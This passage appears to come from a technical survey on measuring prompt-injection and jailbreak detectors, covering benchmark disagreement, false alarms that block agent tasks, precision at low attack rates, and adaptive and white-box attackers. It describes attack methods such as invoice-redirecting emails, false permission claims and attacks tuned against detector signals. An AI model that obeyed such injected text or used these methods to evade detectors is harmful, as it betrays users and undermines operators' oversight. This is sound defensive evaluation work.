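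Measuring errors also requires a definition of an attack, because outsiders often have a legitimate influence on a task. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang et al., 2026) proposes a rule based on who owns the text. A company may set the amount on its own bill, so a changed amount there is not an injection, but an unrelated email that gets the agent to pay a different amount is. A job applicant's résumé may describe the applicant as an expert, but it is an attack if it tells the agent to hire them or falsely states that HR has approved. Without a rule like this, a test can penalize a detector for not flagging ordinary business information.

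### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu applied the procedure to AgentDojo and *τ-bench* (2024). AgentDojo's 97 tasks produced 339 harmless outputs. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent uses 15 tools to look up or change records for a simulated customer. Replaying 675 retail and airline tasks produced 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write, and this produced 584 attacked outputs.

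The third benchmark, BIPIA, comes from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). It tests whether a model follows instructions hidden in outside content that it reads for a user. Liu used 1,200 harmless and 2,435 attacked texts from its emails, tables and programming answers.

Besides the fifteen detectors, Liu tested two judges running on small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both judges are "task-aware", meaning they see the user's request along with the tool output. The table shows the share of attacks that seven of the detectors and both judges caught, with each threshold set to flag 1% of that benchmark's harmless texts.

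| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

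An operator who chose by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which ranked thirteenth of the fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Liu used a rank correlation to measure how well the benchmarks' rankings agree, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. None of these is statistically significant with only fifteen detectors, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But Prismor and Sheltron nearly swap ranks between the two agent benchmarks, so even a good score on one agent is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another.

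The AgentDojo percentages are less precise than they look. Liu used three attack texts, and each changed 144 of the 339 outputs. The test's 585 harmless examples are the remaining 195 outputs, each counted three times, so the 1% threshold depends on how a detector scores one or two outputs. For the Llama judge, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Small differences in the AgentDojo column mean little, but the gap between PIGuard and Horizon-Labs is far too large to be sampling error.

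### Overlap between training and test data

PIGuard's BIPIA score reflects its training. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's training data, along with 31% of the harmless emails. The table counts only the test-half attacks, none of which were in that data. Using the test half alone lowered PIGuard's detection rate only slightly, from 97.9% to 95.1%, because the attacks in both halves have the same style and appear in the same kinds of text. So removing exact duplicates from a test is not enough to make it independent of the training data.

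Horizon-Labs, the leader on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched the five relevant training sources and found no attack text from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent. This fits the earlier finding that PIGuard was no better at detecting an attack inside tool outputs after seeing the attack's words in a short prompt. Training on the same form of input seems to be what helps. The evidence is limited because only two of the fifteen detectors have enough published training data to audit, and the search could find only exact copies.

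*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar problem in new classifiers trained on a language model's internal state, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. On new samples from the same datasets, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.997. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the combined AUROC was 0.912. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

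Another of Fomin's classifiers identified which dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Several datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can label their texts correctly just by recognizing the source. Random splits inflated the scores of the email-agent classifiers in the last section in much the same way. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of confirmed injections on the web to 54 templates, so a random split would put near-copies of most attacks in both the training and test sets.

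### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

False alarms were more consistent than detection. Detectors' false-positive rates on AgentDojo and τ-bench had a rank correlation of 0.67, so an operator can learn something about false alarms from another agent's outputs. Ordinary text is a poor substitute for agent outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

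For users, what matters is how many tasks fail. AgentDojo averages about 3.5 outputs per task (339 ÷ 97). If a detector flags a share $f$ of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, a task with $n$ outputs has a chance of being blocked equal to

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, so this formula predicts that it would block $1 - 0.705^{3.5}$, or about 71%, of tasks. It blocked 59.8% in the replay. The table shows the same comparison for other detectors at their default thresholds.

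| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |

The formula overestimates partly because it assumes every task is of average length. Long tasks trigger several false alarms, but a task can be blocked only once. False alarms also tend to cluster, since a detector that misreads one tool's format may flag its output several times in the same task. Clustering must explain much of the difference between Prompt Guard 1 and ProtectAI v2, because they screened the same tasks and Prompt Guard 1 flagged more outputs but blocked fewer tasks.

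Still, the formula is useful for estimating the effect of longer tasks. A false-positive rate of 1% would block about 3.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, but about 39% of tasks in which the agent reads 50 outputs. Agents that work for hours would need a much lower rate, or a milder response than stopping the task.

Tests with running agents show that these false alarms can keep agents from completing tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that a ProtectAI detector significantly reduced the number of tasks an agent completed. Li and colleagues tested three detectors on AgentDyn, where a checkout page may include a legitimate request to log in. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the software discarded any output that a detector flagged.

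| Detector | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard had very low attack success rates, but mainly because the agents could complete almost no tasks, whether the user's or the attacker's. Prompt Guard 2 didn't reduce utility when there was no attack, but under attack utility fell by more than half, because discarding an attacked output also discards the information in it that the user needs. Operators should therefore count lost tasks both with and without attacks.

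Detectors that prompt a language model may reduce utility less. In tests without attacks, Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that PromptArmor lowered utility from 82.5% to 78.0% on a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks and from 96.0% to 90.5% on one of customer-service tasks. It did not change utility on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each result comes from only a few dozen tasks.

Changing the format of a detector's input can remove some false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, so that PIGuard saw only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. Even with this change, PIGuard was not a good detector for the benchmark, catching only 3.0% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

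### How many alarms are real

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends heavily on how common attacks are. If $p$ is the share of outputs that contain an attack, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose one output in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector matches Horizon-Labs's AgentDojo result of 82.2% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million outputs, it would catch 822 of the 1,000 attacks and flag 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless outputs, so only 7.6% of its alarms would be actual attacks. The table repeats the calculation for other attack rates.

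| Outputs that contain an attack | Attacks caught per million outputs | False alarms per million outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 82,200 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,220 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 822 | 9,990 | 7.6% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% |

The last row uses the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages, but the rate in a targeted inbox could be much higher. In Liu's AgentDojo test, 42% of the outputs contained attacks, so the same detector would have a precision of about 98% there. Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in use.

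When attacks are rare, catching more of them does little to improve precision. If one output in 1,000 contained an attack, a detector that caught every attack but still flagged 1% of harmless outputs would have a precision of only 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 82.2% of attacks would raise precision to 45%.

By the same arithmetic, PromptSleuth's flags could be unreliable despite its low false-negative rate. Wang and colleagues wrongly took that low rate as a sign that the flags are almost always correct. With GPT-4.1-mini, PromptSleuth flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.7% of its flags would be correct, even if it missed no attacks. With GPT-5-mini, 56% of flags would be correct at the false-positive rate from PromptSleuth's own benchmark, but only about 4% at the rate from AgentDojo.

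A low false-negative rate does support trusting the inputs that PromptSleuth doesn't flag. With GPT-4.1-mini and the same assumptions, only about one unflagged input in a million would be an attack.

Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes a lot of harmless data. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs at its default threshold, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. If one output in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught 82.2% of attacks at that threshold, its precision could be anywhere from about 8% to nearly 100%, depending on the true false-positive rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about 3,000 independent harmless outputs with no false alarms. A working agent can produce that many quickly, and running the detector in logging mode is an easy way to collect them. Someone would still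 have to check the flagged outputs, since outputs from real use aren't guaranteed to be harmless.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Average false-positive rates can hide high error rates on particular kinds of text. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject to test whether detectors react to single words. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts and kept 113 words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". A language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of these words, and people checked them. In a typical case, a programmer asks whether it's safe to ignore a warning. Every open detector comparable to InjecGuard that they tested classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly.

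Li and Liu also trained a detector to avoid this mistake. After the first round of training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing flagged tokens, added them to the training data, and trained the detector again.

That detector was an earlier release of PIGuard, which flags a message confirming a password change even though the message contains no instruction. Success on NotInject therefore doesn't guarantee few false alarms on tool outputs, so an operator needs to test the detector on both.

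Newer detectors do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite model flagged 1.77% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. These scores are meaningful only alongside a detection rate, because a detector that never flags anything would also score perfectly. Li and Liu found that two of the models that did well on NotInject in 2024 caught too few attacks.

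Harmless text that contains instructions is even harder to classify. Jia and colleagues point out that AgentDojo and InjecAgent lack harmless instructions that fit the user's task, such as a grammar tool's advice to use the active voice. A detector can therefore score well on those benchmarks by flagging every instruction. Their own benchmark includes such advice, and DataSentinel's false-positive rate on its tool outputs ranged from 0% to 48% depending on the subject area. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms there but missed 70% to 100% of the attacks, although it caught more than half on both of Liu's agent benchmarks. AgentDojo's attacks are unusually blunt orders addressed to the model, which probably makes them easier to recognize.

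### What the task-aware judges show

Intent analysis assumes that it helps to compare a text with the user's task, and Liu's judges are a limited test of that idea. They caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks. On AgentDojo, both did better than nine of the fifteen trained detectors, though neither was trained to detect attacks. The Llama judge can't have memorized AgentDojo, because its training data ends six months before the benchmark appeared. But both judges did much worse than Horizon-Labs, which isn't given the user's request.

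These results don't show how much the request contributed, because Liu doesn't report running the same judges without it. The closest comparison comes from Sheltron, which can accept the user's request as an extra input. Adding the request raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91, so it ranked attacks above harmless outputs more often overall. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of attacks it detected fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and at the default threshold, the share of harmless τ-bench outputs it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the developers may never have trained it to handle a request.

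Each judge also had only one prompt, and wording can greatly affect the results. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts for the same detection task, none of which included the user's request. The share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the prompt that had the highest detection rate, the model flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, so that prompt would be useless for an email agent. Liu's judges might do much better or worse with another prompt, and a current model would probably do better with the same prompt.

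Detectors and judges fail most clearly on planted instructions that ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's. At a 1% false-positive rate on BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of these, but it had trained on very similar examples. Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. The wording of these instructions gives little sign of an attack, since it may include nothing dangerous and no order to disregard earlier instructions.

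These injections are less serious than a stolen invoice, but they still ruin the user's task, and they are common. Three of the templates that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web are requests for random numbers, a story or an editorial. Together they account for 39% of all confirmed injections. The web versions should be easier to catch than BIPIA's because they begin with an order to ignore previous instructions.

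Liu's prompt covered "actions or tasks the user did not ask for", which a task-aware judge should be good at spotting, but it excluded ordinary requests between people. A line in an email asking for a recipe could easily pass as an ordinary request, and in many inboxes it would be one. The judges had to classify it from the text alone, with no information about whether the agent was about to act on it.

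Liu did not test PromptSleuth, IntentGuard, PlanGuard or any other multi-stage system. PromptSleuth looks for unrelated tasks, so it might catch many of these injections, but it could also flag every email in which one colleague asks another for something. IntentGuard should avoid that mistake if the model lists only the requests it intends to follow.

An operator would need to adapt the replay procedure to test these systems. The correct tool calls are harmless actions, so the operator can pass them to PlanGuard and count how many it blocks. IntentGuard needs the model's reasoning, so the operator would have to run the agent on both the clean and the attacked outputs, several times each because the agent's behavior can vary.

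## Testing against attackers who adapt

The replay test in the last section uses static attacks, which stay the same whatever the detector does. Even if a detector catches 95% of them, an attacker who can revise will drop the kinds of text that fail and send variations of one that works, so most of the attacks the detector later faces may come from the 5% it misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

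An adaptive test replaces the fixed collection of attacks with an attacker, who may be a person or a program. The result depends on what the attacker knows, how many tries they get and what counts as success, so it means little unless the evaluator states all three. Calling the test "adaptive" doesn't specify them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers use the word for attackers who know the defense, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target.

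### What the attacker knows and sees

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers with full access to a model, attackers who see its output scores, and attackers who see only its final output. For an agent with a detector, a slightly finer division is useful:

| What the attacker sees | Who might have this access |
|---|---|
| Weights and internal signals of the agent's model and the detector | Anyone, if the operator uses openly released models for both |
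| The detector's score for each try | A customer of a detection service that returns scores |
| The detector's verdict on each try | A user who gets a distinctive refusal whenever the detector flags a message |
| Only the agent's replies | A user whose agent refuses in the same words whatever the reason |
| Only what happens outside the agent | An outsider who emails the agent and waits for invoices to arrive |

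An evaluator shouldn't test only the last row, even though it looks reassuring for the email agent. An outsider who knows which released models the company uses can practice attacks on a private copy with full access, then send only the version that worked. For this reason, He et al. assume that the attacker knows the defense.

With an intent-based detector, an attacker could also know the reference it compares requests with. Someone who knows that an agent may forward invoices to the company's accountants can write a request that sounds like that task. The test attacker should therefore get the system prompt or profile as well as a description of the detector.

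### What counts as success

Text that gets past the detector can still fail as an attack, because the attacker may have softened it so much that the agent ignores it too. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) required its test attacker to get past the detector and make the agent's model carry out the injected task with the same text.

Counting only the attacks a detector misses can make a system look much more vulnerable than it is. In one of their experiments, they used StruQ, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, both as the agent's model and inside a detector. The detector missed 99% of the attacks, but only 5% of those got the model to do the injected task, so the attacker succeeded about 5% of the time.

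The other 95% weren't harmless, though, since the model's score on the user's task fell from 0.65 without an attack to 0.45 with one. An evaluator should therefore record for each try whether the detector passed the text, whether the agent did the injected task, and whether it finished the user's task. Checking that the user's task was finished also exposes defenses that work by refusing everything, a risk that *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* notes.

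### How many tries

The formula for blocked tasks in the last section also works for repeated attacks. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ tries succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - p)^N$. With $p$ at 2%, an attacker has an 18% chance of success within 10 tries and an 87% chance within 100.

The same arithmetic limits what a test with no successful attacks can prove. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate per attempt could still be almost 3% (the upper 95% confidence bound). At that rate, another 100 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluator would need about 2,800 attempts without a success.

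But real targets aren't equally easy, which changes the result a great deal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each harmful request its own chance of success and assumes these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average chance per try is 2% throughout the table, and the middle row uses a Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 9.8$.

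| How the 2% average arises | 1 try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 2% chance | 2% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Chances vary, and most are far below 2% | 2% | 39% | 61% |
| 2% of targets always fall and the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

So the rate per try can't tell an operator what a persistent attacker will achieve. The evaluator has to repeat the attack on each target and count how many targets fall. Feng and colleagues then extend the result to a larger number of tries. If $\text{ASR}(n)$ is the share of targets that fell within $n$ tries, the share for a larger number $N$ is roughly

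$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1 - \text{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The evaluator estimates $\alpha$ from how the successes spread across targets. A small $\alpha$ means many targets are very hard, so the success rate rises slowly with extra tries. From a 39% success rate at 100 tries, the formula predicts 61% at 1,000, as in the table. In jailbreak experiments, Feng and colleagues predicted the rate at 1,000 tries from the results at 100. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The prediction holds only for the same attack program and the same kind of requests, so it won't cover an attacker who switches methods.

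The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

A report should include both the success rate per try and the chance of eventually succeeding against a given target, because they describe different threats. A criminal who sends one email to each of 10,000 companies cares about the rate per try, and 2% would mean 200 victims. Someone who wants one company's invoices cares about the chance of eventually getting them. In the LLMail-Inject contest, only 0.72% of submissions fully succeeded, but that was still more than 3,300 attacks. The rate per try can also fall without any improvement in the defense if an attacker makes many hopeless tries.

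An operator has some control over $N$. If every failed try raises a flag and the operator suspends a user after five flags, an attacker with a 2% chance per try succeeds less than 10% of the time. But false alarms would eventually get honest users suspended too, and the rule does little against outsiders, who can write from new addresses.

### A layered defense and ten tries

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) measures the gap between jailbreak results under static and adaptive attacks. The defense it tests has two layers. First, software marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder. After the model answers, it rereads the answer in a fresh context, and the software replaces the answer with a refusal if the model finds it harmful.

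An earlier version used a classifier to decide which messages needed protection. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. This is the weakness of cascades described in the section on combining stages. Bayoumi and colleagues addressed it by applying both layers to every message.

The static test used one prompt for each of the 300 requests. In the adaptive test, a second language model wrote its own prompt for each request and revised it based on the reply, with up to ten tries per request. It had access only to the replies and to whether each try had failed. The table shows attack success rates for the layered defense and for two simpler ones: a safety reminder alone, and "spotlighting", which marks the message as data.

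| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the static test results for the reminder and spotlighting differed by three requests out of 300, too few to show which defense was better. Against the adaptive attacker, spotlighting failed about twice as often as the reminder. An operator choosing between them by static score could easily have picked the worse one.

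These results also show that some requests are much harder for attackers than others, as Feng and colleagues describe. Against the layered defense, static attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on Qwen and 4.0% on Llama. If those rates applied equally to every request, ten independent tries would have succeeded on 64% of requests on Qwen and 34% on Llama. The actual figures were 45.0% and 11.7%.

Most of the rise on Qwen came from repeated attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues reran the attack on 100 requests, but hid the replies and told the attacker only that each try had failed. Against the layered defense, this attacker succeeded on 41 requests, compared with 11 in the static test and 48 when the attacker could read the replies. The difference between 41 and 48 is not statistically significant. Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much. That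 seems right for vaguer refusals, but faking a success, as ProAct does, could still help.

On 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the layered defense raised wrong refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of the wrong refusals came from the layer that marks the message and adds the reminder. The check on the answer caused 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, yet it accounted for most of the layered defense's advantage over spotlighting in Qwen's static test. A version with only that check might balance protection and wrong refusals better, but it was not tested.

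Bayoumi and colleagues attacked their own defense with a general-purpose attack program that used a small model. The program didn't know which defense it faced and had only ten tries, so they describe the adaptive rates as lower bounds. The test also covered only text answers, with no tools or planted instructions.

Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that beat a defended Qwen and replayed them once against Llama behind the same defense, and only 7% worked. Adaptive attacks therefore become a static test when they are reused on another system, and they may make that system look much safer than it is. Running a new attack is practical at this scale, since each request took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card.

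### Attackers with full access to the detector

In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Intention Analysis) tested detectors against a much better-informed attacker in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. This attacker could read the model's weights and every detail of the detector. The researchers designed a separate attack for each detector, which searched for text that made the model comply while keeping that detector's signal low.

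The MTK paper tested attacks on four existing detectors that read a model's internal signals, and on its own detector, MTK. MTK keeps 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer of the model, it ranks all of them by how close their internal states are to the new prompt's, and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. It flags the new prompt if the sequence of ranks across layers is unlike those of harmless prompts.

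| Detector | Attack makes Llama2-7B comply | Detector catches the attack, Llama2-7B | Joint success, Llama2-7B | Joint success, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 72% | 76% | 17% | 13% |

HiddenDetect compares the model's state with a refusal direction, much as SENTINEL's scoring step does. It caught 83% of static attacks, but its detection rate collapsed against adaptive ones. PVDetector also relies on a single direction at each layer, and its false-negative rate stayed at 0% in its developers' own adaptive test. HiddenDetect's result is a good reason for another team to repeat that test.

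Joint success here is the share of attacks that make the model comply multiplied by the share that the detector misses. That is correct only if the two are independent, and they may well not be. For MTK on Llama2, the model complied with 72% of attacks and the detector missed 24%, so the true joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. Counting the attacks that both made the model comply and got past the detector would have given the true rate.

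The criterion is still much better than looking at detection alone. In one variant of the attack on MTK, the detector caught only 29% of attempts, but the model complied with just 21% of them, and the joint rate, the share that both evaded the detector and got the model to comply, was 15%. Across all the variants on Llama2, the joint rate never exceeded 19%.

MTK's advantage may partly reflect a weaker attack. The attacks on the other detectors could use each detector's own signal to adjust the text. MTK's ranking step provides no such signal, so Zhang and colleagues had to target a substitute that only approximates the ranks. They also designed the attacks on every detector, so an outside team might do better against MTK.

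The study also measured false alarms on harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. Zhang and colleagues set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, then tested it on look-alikes from OR-Bench. SelfDefend, which uses a language model as a judge and is the closest of these to intent analysis, caught 99% of static attacks but flagged 55% of the look-alikes. HSF flagged 32% and GradCuff 12%. The false alarm rate barely changed or fell for three others, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that it rose sharply for most detectors. MTK flagged only 2%, but a quarter of its harmless reference prompts also came from OR-Bench.

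Adding look-alikes to the other detectors' training data cut SelfDefend's false alarms to 26% with no loss of detection. SaP's false alarms fell from 3% to 1%, but the share of attacks it caught also fell, from 73% to 41%. An operator who retrains a detector to reduce false alarms should therefore repeat the attack tests afterward.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

A test can include many attacks and still not be thorough. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents retrained on a larger collection of successful attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The finding comes from the paper on PIPETTE by He and colleagues.

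He et al. ran two attack-writing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained models to resist each collection of attacks and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table shows how many tasks were hijacked by the most successful of these three attacks.

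| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The result is weaker than "three of four" suggests. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of a larger one. On Qwen, the two training methods gave opposite results, and the headline result depends on a difference of eight tasks. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the absolute rates are higher than a random sample would give. The results do show that more attacks don't guarantee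 a better defense.

He and colleagues found more direct evidence that the collections repeat themselves. They had a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent, and software grouped the descriptions into techniques. A language model then rated how well the techniques found so far explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen, RL-Hammer's collection leveled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. When He and colleagues rewarded their own program for finding new techniques, its collection reached about 0.60. The exact values are uncertain because a model assigned them, but the leveling off is hard to explain unless RL-Hammer and PISmith were mostly rewording a few techniques. Both included incentives for variety, but these measured differences in wording.

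The same problem affects tests of detectors. If 7,000 attacks use ten techniques, a detection rate of 99% may mean only that the detector recognizes those ten. A confidence interval that treats the attacks as 7,000 independent samples will be far too narrow. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the number of techniques and the detection rate for each, and by giving the lowest rate as much prominence as the average.

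Static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the agents that He and colleagues trained. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. With only 40 tasks, even a measured rate of 0% is consistent with a true rate of about 7%.

### Does the intent really stay the same?

PromptSleuth assumes that attackers can change their wording endlessly but not their intent. If that were fully true, an adaptive attacker would gain little except by misleading the analyzing model. The attacker's aim does stay the same, but PromptSleuth compares the task the text appears to request with the permitted task. An attacker can change the apparent task by presenting the unwanted action as a step in the permitted one.

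DataSentinel's adaptive tests suggest that attacks are harder to detect when the injected task resembles the permitted one. The injected task was always to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The detector missed at most 6% of attacks when the permitted task was something else, such as summarizing, but up to 87% when it was the same kind of judgment. Liu and colleagues explain that in the second case the attacker can change the answer by altering the data, without adding an instruction. DataSentinel looks for instructions and doesn't compare tasks, so these figures don't apply directly to PromptSleuth. Nasr and colleagues also broke DataSentinel, along with 11 other defenses, so even the 6% figure applies only to the attacks its developers tried.

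A detector that sees the user's request can also miss injections that resemble the user's task. In Liu's static tests on BIPIA, the task-aware judge running on Qwen caught 61% to 69% of injections involving code, but only 1% of those related to the user's task. Sheltron, a trained classifier that doesn't see the request, caught 87% of the related ones. Knowing the permitted task did not help this judge catch related injections, though a better judge might close much of the gap.

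False claims of permission are even harder to detect. On the near-identical email pairs from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The agent's action is harder to disguise than the planted text. An attacker can change how the text justifies forwarding the invoices, but the attack works only if the agent issues a command containing the attacker's address, so the same address check applies to every version. IntentGuard's performance also dropped fairly little when attackers adapted to it. Checking commands still can't catch attacks that leave the commands looking normal, such as one that puts a wrong total into a summary.

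An adaptive test of an intent-based detector should keep the unwanted action fixed and let the attacker vary the reason given for it. The reasons can range from ones unrelated to the user's task to false claims that the task requires the action. For each attack, the evaluator can add a harmless message in which the same reason is true, such as an email from a supplier whose account number really has changed. A detector that flags both messages is reacting to the stated reason whether or not it is true, and will block real suppliers.
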